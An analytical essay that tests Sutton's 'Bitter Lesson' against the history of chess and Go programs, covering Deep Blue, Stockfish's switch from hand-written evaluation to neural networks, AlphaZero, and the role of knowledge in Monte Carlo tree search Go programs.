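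Monty Newborn, a chess programmer and tournament organiser, had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 rating points. If an extra ply takes 5.5 times the work, or about two and a half doublings, it should add about 250. Thompson found that this held at depths of four to six ply, before the gains began to shrink. With only twenty games per pairing, chance alone could easily move the 240-point figure by 100 points in either direction. Thompson later recalled a rough calculation from that period that put world-championship strength at 12 or 13 ply, about the depth of Deep Blue's full-width search in 1997.

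Whether the gains from deeper search shrank was still an open question in the 1990s. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reported that several experiments had found a constant benefit, with the deeper program scoring about 80% whatever the depth. In Othello and checkers, each further ply helped less than the one before, and the paper argued that the same is true in chess. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) called the apparently steady gains in chess misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs.

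If searching deeper improves play less and less, better knowledge becomes relatively more valuable. In Othello, Michael Buro found that an older program, Bill, had to search eight or nine ply to play about as well as his own program, Logistello, did at three, because Logistello evaluated positions better. However, Buro had set the evaluation's weights automatically, from millions of positions, so the example favours learned knowledge over weights that people choose.

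Specialists in search concluded that programs would need more knowledge. After their checkers program Chinook lost to the world champion in 1992, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) wrote in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that existing brute-force techniques alone would not beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. Just before the Kasparov rematch, Marsland and Björnsson predicted that researchers would put less effort into search algorithms and more into knowledge. These researchers had not spent their careers avoiding search, so their interest in knowledge doesn't put them on the losing side in Sutton's account.

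### The dissenters

The strongest opposition came from people who had taken up chess to study intelligence. When Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote about their chess program in 1958, they valued such work as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought, so a program that found good moves in some other way would not have served their purpose. Marsland wrote in 1991 that the AI community still did not readily accept that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of knowledge. He added that almost every method "proposed by reputable AI experts" for chess had failed. This evidence would support Sutton well if he had been writing about AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s.

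Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, came closest to the researcher Sutton describes. He spent many years on a program meant to choose moves as a master does, but it never became a serious competitor. He died in 1995, however, so he can't have been among those dismayed by the 1997 match.

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, a former world correspondence chess champion, is harder to classify as an opponent of brute-force search. He believed in chess knowledge, but in the 1980s he and Carl Ebeling built Hitech, a fast search machine that was among the strongest of its time. He also made a version called Lotech, with most of the knowledge removed, and found that extra speed strengthened the two at very different rates. A similar experiment would be useful for Deep Blue. Berliner was not trying to keep machines from winning, since he also administered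 the Fredkin Prize, which offered $100,000 to the first program to reach world-champion level.

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, supported the idea that chess could be for AI what the fruit fly *Drosophila* had been for genetics, a simple case from which to learn general principles. He and others used chess to study particular parts of intelligence. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that a new history of computer chess left out this work because it had nothing to do with tournaments.

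McCarthy's article, which appeared in *Science* less than a month after the match, contains the clearest statement of the dissenters' case. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing: "we would have very fast fruit flies" and some science. He named three things that people do when they play and that he thought programs would need for harder problems:

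- They consider only the more promising moves.
- They recognise that a move which failed in one position will probably fail in a similar one.
- They divide a position into parts, analyse each part somewhat separately, and then consider how the parts interact.

Early programs had used the first two, but programmers dropped both as computers became faster. McCarthy illustrated the third by imagining chess on an 8-by-32 board. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they would split the board into regions, while existing programs would face too many moves to search deeply.

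McCarthy did not deny that examining every move had made programs stronger. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. He had already called for new forms of competition that would be more useful to AI in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), so the proposal was not a reaction to defeat.

Some of the people who had made search succeed shared his disappointment. In the preface to a book on computer chess, Thompson (1990) hoped that Go would become the *Drosophila* of AI "where chess has failed". Mikhail Donskoy had worked on Kaissa, the first world computer champion, and Jonathan Schaeffer had written the program Phoenix. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) described how computer chess had lost its prominent place in AI research. According to Ensmenger, they thought it unfortunate that the field had received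 an idea as powerful as search so early.

### Reactions to the match

No survey appears to record what computer-chess researchers thought in 1997, and Sutton gives no figures to support his "majority". Individuals' published reactions are the best available evidence.

Schaeffer and Plaat, themselves members of the computer-chess community, called Deep Blue's 1997 victory the field's "holy grail" and said the team deserved the community's hearty congratulations. They also said that most of the community had not expected a win so soon. Forecasts had varied widely for years. At a panel in 1984, Newborn predicted that computers would surpass every human player within five years, two other programmers expected it around the end of the century, and Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". Many chess programmers were surprised in 1997, but that does not mean they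 were dismayed.

AI researchers disagreed about what the result meant. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, wrote before the rematch that a win should be "heralded as a glorious success for AI". He criticized IBM, whose website said that Deep Blue did not use AI at all. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted telling his students a year earlier that such a win was many years away. He wrote that many commentators were now dismissing the machine's search as "blind". He disagreed with them, because the individual steps of any truly intelligent computer would look just as blind. McDermott's article is evidence that people belittled the victory much as Sutton remembers, but he doesn't identify them as chess researchers.

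The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a better-known remark: "My God, I used to think chess required thought", and added that he now realised it didn't. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, but the newspaper article he cites dates from 1996, the year of the first match. Hofstadter was in any case commenting on what chess revealed about the mind and had no rival program to defend.

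McCarthy is the only prominent critic whose published reaction closely matches the one Sutton describes. He argued that Deep Blue's method would not carry over to harder problems and that people play differently. Sutton's "most" could also refer only to chess researchers who had relied on human understanding, rather than to all chess researchers. McCarthy would then be one example, but that group was small by 1997, and there would still be no count showing that most of them reacted this way. Sutton also says the researchers were "not good losers". Schaeffer and Plaat report that many observers thought Kasparov, who had again suggested that IBM cheated, came across as a bad loser, but he was a player, not one of the researchers Sutton describes.

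## How long hand-written evaluation lasted in chess after 1997

Hand-written evaluation remained part of the strongest chess programs for 23 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and in that time programs that used it on ordinary computers overtook the best human players. The chess program Stockfish has won most of the major computer championships since 2014. Its developers added a neural network in 2020 and deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023. Sutton's chess passage stops at 1997, but the later years are a better test of his claim that built-in knowledge eventually stops helping and does worse than learning.

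### Deep Blue's level on an ordinary computer

In late 2006, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik played six games in Bonn against Deep Fritz, a commercial program. He lost 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). The German weekly Jungle World reported that the program ran on two Intel Core 2 Duo processors with four gigabytes of memory. Friedel's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (2022) gives its speed as 9.46 million positions a second, about a thirteenth of Deep Blue's average in 1997.

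The score slightly overstates how well Deep Fritz did. In game 2, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate on the next move in a position that should have been a draw. Had he drawn that game, he would have lost the match by 3.5 to 2.5, as Kasparov did. But Kramnik had received a copy of the program to study months earlier, and he could see its screen while it played from its opening book. Ratings also suggest that programs for ordinary computers had caught up by then. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list, compared with 2851 for Kasparov, the highest-rated human player.

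Since Deep Fritz was so much slower than Deep Blue, better software must have made up much of the difference. A series of blog posts tried to measure how much software had improved by running Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that still had a hand-written evaluation, at the speed of older computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) started from a known rating of 3302 at 17.5 million positions a move. It matched Stockfish against a copy with half the thinking time, repeated this with the time halved at each step, and added up the losses in rating. At 136,500 positions a move, Stockfish's rating was still 2977, and at 68,300 it was 2802, slightly below Kasparov's.

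By this estimate, a good home computer from 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level with software from 2016. In practice, PC programs didn't reach that level until about 2006. An earlier version of the experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that a computer from 1994 would have been enough, but it relied on general measures of processor speed instead of the chess benchmarks used in the later version.

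Deep Blue searched 23 billion positions in three minutes, more than 100,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needed for a similar rating. This ratio is very rough, because the ratings come from games between computers and may not match the human scale. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the software had improved so much that Stockfish 8 needed less than a thousandth as many positions.

Stockfish 8 kept most of its advantage at 1997 speeds, although the advantage shrank on the slowest machines. This suggests that adaptation to bigger computers is not the main reason newer programs are better. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised that possible explanation in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*.

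A third post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, reversed the experiment. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in those years. Giving the old version eight times the computation raised its rating by 189 points. The full gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so faster hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the progress and better software for the rest. The experiment covered only fast games. Stockfish 13 also already had a neural network, so the software's share can't all be credited to human chess knowledge.

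Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) reached a very different figure in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson, who built Belle.) They compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in playing strength, and that a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. But programs on faster computers were usually also newer and better written, so a comparison across decades tends to credit computing power with gains that came from better software. The Stockfish experiments avoid this problem by running different software at the same speed, though they cover a much shorter period.

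Improvements in software also depended partly on computation. Stockfish's developers wrote its evaluation, but they used a great deal of computation to tune it and decide which chess ideas to keep, playing thousands of fast test games on computers lent by volunteers. Deep Blue's designers, by contrast, tuned its evaluation mostly by hand.

### What AlphaZero knew about chess

In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applied the self-play method of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list everything specific to the games that they built into it:

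- grids of inputs and outputs that match the layout of the board;
- the rules, which the program used to work out the results of moves and to score finished games;
- inputs and outputs based on the rules, such as whether a side may still castle and how each piece can move;
- the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness to add when the program explored;
- a maximum length for a game, after which it counted as a draw.

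None of this is advice about how to play well, but the grid is a design assumption, and so is convolution, which treats every part of the board alike. This suits Go better than chess, where a pawn's possible moves depend on its row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Even so, AlphaZero used the same kind of network for both games.

AlphaZero's network took a position and produced a probability for each legal move and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). AlphaZero used these in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of moves from many simulated continuations and explores the promising ones most. At each step, a simulation favoured moves that had a high probability, had led to good values and had received few visits so far. When a simulation reached a new position, the network estimated its value, and the program averaged the values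 along each branch. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

After a game, training adjusted the network's weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, p is the probability it gave to each move, π is the share of the search that went to that move, and θ is the network's weights. The sum runs over all legal moves, and the last term discourages very large weights. If the network predicts a value of 0.2 for a player who goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up. If the network gives a bishop move a probability of 0.3 but 70% of the search's simulations go to that move, training pushes the probability towards 0.7, because the second term is smallest when p matches π. The network therefore learns to predict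 what the search will find, and the improved network makes the next search better.

AlphaZero started with random weights and played 44 million games of chess against itself in about nine hours. It passed Stockfish's level after four hours. The short time is a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised neural-network chips generated the games, which would have taken one chip about five years.

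### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero first played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Both programs had one minute for each move, but Stockfish normally uses less time on easy moves so that it has more for hard ones. It had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, which is very little for 64 processing threads. The version used was also about a year old and played without an opening book.

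DeepMind answered most of these objections in the version published in *Science* in December 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a new match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches by large margins against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

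AlphaZero scored 57.45% in the second match, a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half its lead in the first. The first match may have exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, although the second also had more draws, which compress rating differences. The hardware was still unequal, because AlphaZero had the same number of processor cores as Stockfish plus four neural-network chips that Stockfish could not use. But AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so the result did not depend on a narrow advantage in speed.

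### Why fewer positions can mean more computation

AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than its opponents. The figures below come from the programs' developers, except for Deep Fritz's, which Friedel reported.

| Program | Positions per second | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million on average | hand-written, on special chips |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | 9.5 million | hand-written |
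| Stockfish 8, in the AlphaZero matches | 60–70 million | hand-written |
| AlphaZero, chess | 60,000–80,000 | large neural network |
| AlphaZero, Go | 16,000 | large neural network |
| Stockfish 18, 2026 | over 500 million on the best hardware | small neural network |

AlphaGo fits the same pattern. DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the professional Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. But Thompson and colleagues estimate that the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, used roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, with about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times as powerful.

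The total computation is the number of positions multiplied by the work done on each. Suppose that a hand-written evaluation takes 2,000 operations and a large network takes a billion. A program that scores 60 million positions a second with the hand-written evaluation performs 120 billion operations a second. A program that scores 60,000 positions a second with the network performs 60 trillion, or 500 times as many. AlphaZero's low position count is therefore not evidence that it relied less on computation than Deep Blue did.

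AlphaZero does show a different way of using computation. Silver and colleagues point out that its selective search is arguably closer to how people play, and to the selective strategy that Shannon favoured in 1950. Slate and Atkin gave up that strategy in 1973, but AlphaZero made it work by learning which moves to consider. The idea that lost in chess in the 1970s was therefore partly right, but people could not write down the judgement it required.

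### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers built a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, and entered it in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs. Leela did not immediately displace hand-written evaluation. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish beat Leela in the final of February 2019, with 10 wins, 9 losses and 81 draws, and again in July 2020, by 23 wins to 16. Stockfish still used its hand-written evaluation in both finals, the second more than two years after AlphaZero.

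That changed with Stockfish 12, in September 2020. It introduced an NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network", a design that came from shogi programs. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square in relation to the king, and its first layer adds up a list of weights for each piece. When a knight moves, the program updates the total by subtracting the weights for the knight's old square and adding those for the new one. Only the small layers that follow need a full calculation. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor in an alpha-beta search of many millions of positions a second.

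The first networks learned to predict the scores that Stockfish gave to millions of positions after a moderately deep search. At the time, those scores came from the hand-written evaluation, so its chess knowledge helped to train the networks that replaced it. According to Chess Programming Wiki, the Leela team provided billions of training positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021. For Stockfish 19, the latest version, the Stockfish team used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network. Since Leela learned from self-play, the original hand-written evaluation now has little or no direct part in the training.

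After 2020, Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation in the program but stopped improving it. They deleted it in July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first release without it. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation that the old code made up about a quarter of the program but was used only when one side was already far ahead in material, because speed mattered more than accuracy in those positions.

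Deleting the hand-written evaluation made Stockfish slightly weaker. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the new version lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points, with margins of error of about one point. The developers accepted this because the code was no longer worth maintaining. The decision fits Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge makes a program more complicated, but the tests show that the knowledge still helped slightly when they removed it.

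The loss was small because by 2023 the network was already scoring almost every position, not because the two evaluations were nearly equal. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, put the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 81%. The old evaluation was still good by most standards. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a user reported that Stockfish 16 with its network switched off was still among the top 14 or 15 programs. It was also 30 to 40 points stronger than the last version from before the network. Since the developers had not changed the hand-written evaluation in the meantime, the gain presumably came from better search.

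### What the leading programs contain in 2026

Stockfish won its twelfth TCEC title in a row in April 2026, beating a newcomer called Reckless by 59 to 41. The two engines are closer in other rankings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) has Reckless eight points ahead of Stockfish 18 on one list and seven behind on another, both for games that start with the pieces rearranged. Leela is about 20 points behind Reckless on the first list, with a margin of error of about the same size. Testers were only beginning to rate Stockfish 19, which its developers measured as up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18.

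Both Stockfish and Reckless combine a small neural network with alpha-beta search, so the method that won in chess is not quite AlphaZero's. Stockfish's search also still contains chess-specific rules, many of which Silver and colleagues had described in the version that AlphaZero played:

- It runs a quiescence search of captures before using the network's score.
- It assigns each type of piece a value, and tends to try captures of valuable pieces first.
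- It works out whether a series of captures on one square would lose material, and uses the answer to skip or shorten some lines.
- It uses the null move, in which a side passes its turn, but not when that side has only its king and pawns, because being forced to move is often a disadvantage in such endings.

People also still choose some of the network's inputs. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added "Threat Inputs", which represent which pieces attack which others. For instance, a knight attacking a pawn on a particular square can have its own input. According to the Stockfish team, these inputs made the program's evaluations more accurate. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some redundant threat inputs. Three years after deleting their hand-written evaluation, the developers were again improving the program with features they chose. But the new features only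 describe the position, and training determines how much each is worth.

### Whether a 23-year delay fits the lesson

Learning eventually replaced hand-written evaluation in chess, as Sutton's thesis predicts, but there is little sign that the older approach had stopped improving first. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes progress as fairly regular, and Stockfish won the championship with a hand-written evaluation only weeks before its developers adopted the network. These results show that programs with hand-written knowledge were still getting stronger when a better method overtook them. Search and hardware were improving too, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from evaluation.

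This knowledge also doesn't seem to have kept people from trying to learn an evaluation. Silver and colleagues describe several attempts. In 1995, NeuroChess used a neural network with 175 hand-written features and won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary program. In 2015, Giraffe learned by self-play and reached roughly the level of an international master, far below the best programs of the time. Until AlphaZero, chess programs with neural networks could not compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluations.

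Hand-written evaluation may have lasted because it worked better on slow computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Leela lost more strength than Stockfish 8 on such machines and needed about twice the computation to reach a rating of 3000. Leela's developers had not designed it for slow computers, and NNUE might have done better. But the result supports Sutton's explanation that the best method depends on how much computation is available. It gives less support to his claim that built-in knowledge inhibits progress, especially since Stockfish's old evaluation provided the training data for its first networks.

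The delay is the largest problem for the essay. Sutton writes that the advantage of computation appears over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. In chess evaluation, that advantage took more than two decades to appear, and a programmer who decided in 1997 to keep improving hand-written features would have been right for most of a career. When Sutton posted the essay in March 2019, Stockfish still relied on hand-written evaluation and had beaten Leela in the TCEC final the month before. Stockfish's developers abandoned hand-written evaluation as their main method the following year, so in chess the essay was more accurate as a forecast than as an account of 1997.

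## What Go programs used before AlphaGo

Go programs improved from weak to strong amateur level between 2006 and 2013, mainly because of a new way to search the whole board, as Sutton's account would predict. But the strongest also used hand-made patterns, expert rules, opening moves and statistics from human games, and in tests they were much weaker without this knowledge. Sutton's statement that all the earlier efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse" is therefore wrong for this period.

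### Why chess-style search failed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a connected block comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point beside it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A typical position on the full board offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Even at its best, alpha-beta would have to score 2 × 250² − 1 = 124,999 final positions to look four ply ahead, about 50 times as many as in chess.

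The lack of a fast evaluation function was a bigger obstacle. Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that the small 9-by-9 board has about as many legal moves as chess and fewer possible positions, yet chess methods had not produced a program that could beat experienced players on it. A chess program gets a useful score by counting pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive, which can take many moves to work out. Misjudging one large group makes the whole score wrong. Quiescence search doesn't help much, because most Go positions are unsettled even when neither side can capture anything.

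*Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) reports that a chess program on a personal computer could examine 100,000 positions before each move, while Fotland's Go program examined fewer than 100.

### Knowledge and local search in the older programs

David Fotland began developing his Go program, The Many Faces of Go, in 1982, and it won the United States computer championship in 1988, 1991 and 1992. Its playing code was about 30,000 lines long. It had about 200 rules for suggesting moves, a library of more than 36,000 moves from standard corner openings (joseki), and hundreds of patterns that each covered an 8-by-8 area and were linked to moves worth trying there. Fotland concluded that "large searches are impractical, and a knowledge intensive approach is required", which is very close to the attitude Sutton describes.

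Yet the program also searched. It used alpha-beta to work out whether it could capture or save a particular block of stones, and it looked ahead on the full board along sequences that its patterns and rules suggested. Other programs of the period worked in a similar way. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, list the usual parts of such a program, which include:

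- several thousand hand-made patterns and a book of corner openings;
- an influence function, which spreads out from each stone to estimate who will own the empty points;
- a module for reading ladders, which are long chases in which nearly every move is forced;
- separate searches for capturing blocks and for deciding whether a group would live or die;
- a shallow search of the whole board that considered very few moves.

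Programmers added more of these local searches as computers became faster. They avoided brute-force search of the whole board because it took too much computation, but they searched wherever a question was small enough to answer. Sutton's phrase "avoiding search" is accurate only for the full board.

Go programs improved slowly in the 1990s. Each year the winner of the Ing Cup, the main computer Go tournament, played young players, often trainee professionals, and received extra stones at the start as a handicap. Goliath first won with 17 extra stones in 1991, and Handtalk won with 11 in 1997. When the tournament ended in 2000, no program had won with nine, the largest handicap that players normally use.

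### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Bernd Brügmann found a way around the evaluation problem in 1993. His program Gobble played many random games, called playouts, from the current position to the end, where the score is easy to calculate. It preferred the moves that won most often. Gobble was much weaker than the knowledge-based programs, and researchers did little with the idea for several years. Coulom says in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that they did not take it seriously.

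Gobble misjudged some moves because random playouts often miss good replies. If a move has a single refutation among 80 possible answers, it will win most of its playouts and look excellent. Rémi Coulom dealt with this in 2006 by storing the early moves of the playouts in a tree and using the results to decide which moves to try next. He called the method Monte Carlo tree search and used it in his program Crazy Stone. That year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, a general rule for choosing moves within such a tree. The program MoGo was the first to use UCT in Go.

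The search repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing a move at each position according to the results so far.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. **Simulation.** It plays a random or partly random game from there to the end.
4. **Backpropagation.** It records the win or loss at every position it passed through in the tree.

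In a common version of UCT, the program selects the move with the highest value of

w/n + √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have tried the move, w is the number of those that won, and N is the number of simulations through the position. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has rarely tried.

Suppose a program has run 20 simulations from a position with three possible moves. Move A has won 6 of 10, B has won 3 of 6, and C has won 1 of 4. The formula gives A 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, B 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21 and C 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12. The program simulates B next, although A has the better record, because B's second term is larger after fewer simulations. If B loses that simulation, its score falls to 0.43 + 0.66 = 1.09, and the program goes back to A. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has simulated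 most.

The program applies the same rule to the opponent's moves, which solves Gobble's problem. Once the program finds a refutation in its simulations, it chooses that reply for the opponent more and more often, and the original move's win rate drops. With enough simulations, the values approach those of a full minimax search. The method needs no evaluation function and no knowledge beyond the rules, so it is general in Sutton's sense.

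Crazy Stone was soon competitive on the small board. Against GNU Go, a strong free program of the older type, it won 25% of its games with 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Each match had only 100 games, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Coulom noticed that Crazy Stone won by playing better across the whole board and lost mostly to deep local tactics, such as ladders, which GNU Go handled easily.

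Programs with tree search have won every full-board Go tournament at the Computer Olympiad since 2007. In 2008 MoGo beat a professional, Kim Myungwan, with nine extra stones, and in 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a former world champion, with four. By the end of 2013, Zen and Crazy Stone were ranked 6 dan, which is the highest normal amateur grade and about four stones below the best professionals.

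### What happened when programmers took the knowledge out

Even the first version of Crazy Stone used some Go knowledge. In its playouts, an ordinary move had a weight of 1, while a move that captured enemy stones usually got an extra 10,000 for each stone. Coulom chose these weights by hand and called them arbitrary.

MoGo used hand-made patterns of 3 by 3 points in its playouts to find sensible replies next to the last move. Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, say the patterns were modelled on those of an earlier program called Indigo. They report that with 70,000 simulations a move on the small board, MoGo won 41.2% of its games against GNU Go without the patterns and 80% with them, a gain of about 300 Elo points.

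More computation helped MoGo less than the patterns did. Without the patterns, it won 26% of its games with 5 seconds a move and 51.5% with 60 seconds, so twelve times as much time added about 190 Elo points. If each further doubling had added as much, MoGo would have needed roughly 50 times the computation to match the gain from the patterns, or about 11 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. The estimate is crude, but it shows why programmers wanted the patterns and why Sutton would expect the advantage to run out.

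Crazy Stone learned its later patterns from human examples. Coulom's *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* treats each move in a game record as the winner of a contest against the other legal moves. Each move is a "team" of features, such as making a capture or being close to the last move, and training gives every feature a strength. A move's strength is the product of its features' strengths. For example, a move that rescues a block from capture (11.37), is near the edge (1.49), lies close to the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08) and falls on disputed territory (1.41) has a strength of about 209. Its probability of being played is 209 divided by the total strength of all legal moves.

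Coulom trained this model on only 652 games between strong amateurs. It correctly predicted 34.9% of the moves in other games. Crazy Stone used a simple version of the model in its playouts and the full version to rank the moves at each position in the tree. It searched only the highest-ranked moves and added more as the number of simulations grew, a technique called progressive widening.

*Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007) reports the most detailed test of MoGo, adding one component at a time. The table gives these results along with Coulom's. The two programs played under different conditions, so only the changes within each program's results are comparable.

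| Program and board | Component added | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo, 9×9 | none (random playouts) | 1.8% |
| | hand-made playout rules | 23.9% |
| | rapid move estimates | 60.5% |
| | evaluation learned by self-play | 69% |
| Crazy Stone, 9×9 | none | 38.2% |
| | learned patterns in playouts | 68.2% |
| | learned patterns in the tree | 90.6% |
| Crazy Stone, 19×19 | none | 0% |
| | learned patterns in playouts | 0% |
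| | learned patterns in the tree | 37.5% |
| | four times the thinking time | 57.1% |

The rapid move estimates, known as RAVE, gave MoGo its largest gain in percentage points. RAVE rates a move using every simulation in which it is played at any later stage, so one simulation provides information about many moves. RAVE contains no advice about Go, but its design assumes that a good move now will often still be good a few moves later.

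Crazy Stone's results on the full board are the clearest evidence against Sutton's word "irrelevant". Tree search without the patterns lost all 192 games. The patterns also did badly without search, and Coulom writes that always playing the most probable move produces "a terribly weak Go player". Together they matched the strongest programs of the older type, and the combination improved further with more computation.

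### Where extra simulations stopped helping

Sutton says that built-in knowledge "plateaus", and in these programs the returns from tree search were shrinking too. Couëtoux and colleagues report matches in which MoGo played a copy of itself that ran half as many simulations. On the full board, the version with 2,000 simulations a move beat the one with 1,000 in 90.5% of games, a lead of about 390 Elo points. At 512,000 against 256,000, the stronger version won only 58.5% of games, a lead of about 60 points.

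Races to capture were one cause. When two groups threaten each other, the side that can fill the other's empty points first wins, and the order in which it fills them often doesn't matter. A person counts the points on each side, while a tree search treats every order as a different line and spends its time comparing them. The random playouts also rarely resolve the race correctly, so running more of them doesn't help.

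Programmers responded by putting more knowledge into the playouts, and the program Zen was a leading example. By 2013, Couëtoux and colleagues considered human expertise "critical for reaching a competitive playing level". They also thought the playout rules and the knowledge in the tree mattered much more than the formula for balancing old and new moves.

### Self-play in Go and other games

Sutton writes that learning a value function by self-play was important in Go "as it was in many other games". The best early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had described in 1988. In this method, a program adjusts its estimate of each position's value towards its estimate for the next position.

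The first version of TD-Gammon received only the positions of the pieces. After about 300,000 games against itself, it played roughly as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had hand-made features and had learned from expert moves. This strongly supports Sutton. But Tesauro then gave TD-Gammon the hand-made features too, and it became clearly stronger. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. That version also had more training and a short search, so the features don't explain the whole improvement.

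Gelly and Silver also mention successes for temporal-difference learning in chess, checkers and Othello. Each program used a weighted sum of features and learned the weights through training. The chess program learned mostly from games against opponents on an internet server, so it isn't a good example of self-play.

Self-play had much less success in Go before AlphaGo. Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo trained a neural network this way, but he designed the network around Go concepts such as connections between stones, and it reached only a weak amateur level. David Silver, who later led the work on AlphaGo, developed RLGO with Sutton and Martin Müller. RLGO used self-play to learn the value of every possible pattern up to 3 by 3 points, with very little hand-written knowledge.

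RLGO's evaluation raised MoGo's win rate from 60.5% to 69% when MoGo used it as a first guess about new positions in the tree, and it worked better than a hand-made alternative. RLGO's rules did poorly in the playouts, even though they beat MoGo's hand-made rules by a wide margin when the two played each other directly. In a test with 5,000 simulations a move, MoGo won 48.6% of its games against GNU Go with the hand-made playouts, 9.4% with RLGO's and 8.9% with random ones. This surprised Gelly and Silver, who suggest that playout rules can choose stronger moves and still have a bias that steers the playouts towards unlikely results, which makes the search's predictions less accurate.

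Even the gain in the tree is doubtful, because Couëtoux and colleagues write that nobody reproduced the results with values from reinforcement learning and that MoGo's developers removed those values. Sutton's remark about self-play in Go therefore applies to AlphaGo and its successors, not to the programs that first made search effective in Go.

### Which of the older knowledge survived

The Many Faces of Go shows most directly what happened to the older work. Fotland added Monte Carlo tree search to his existing program, and in 2008 it won the Computer Olympiad on both the small board and the full board, where it won all 12 of its games. Game AI Forum's *Many Faces of Go* reproduces his 2010 description of the program, which still had its opening libraries, its patterns for choosing and discarding moves, and its alpha-beta engine for local search. A champion program therefore still contained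 much of what Sutton calls irrelevant, but it's uncertain how much the old engine contributed, because Fotland doesn't seem to have published results for the new search without it.

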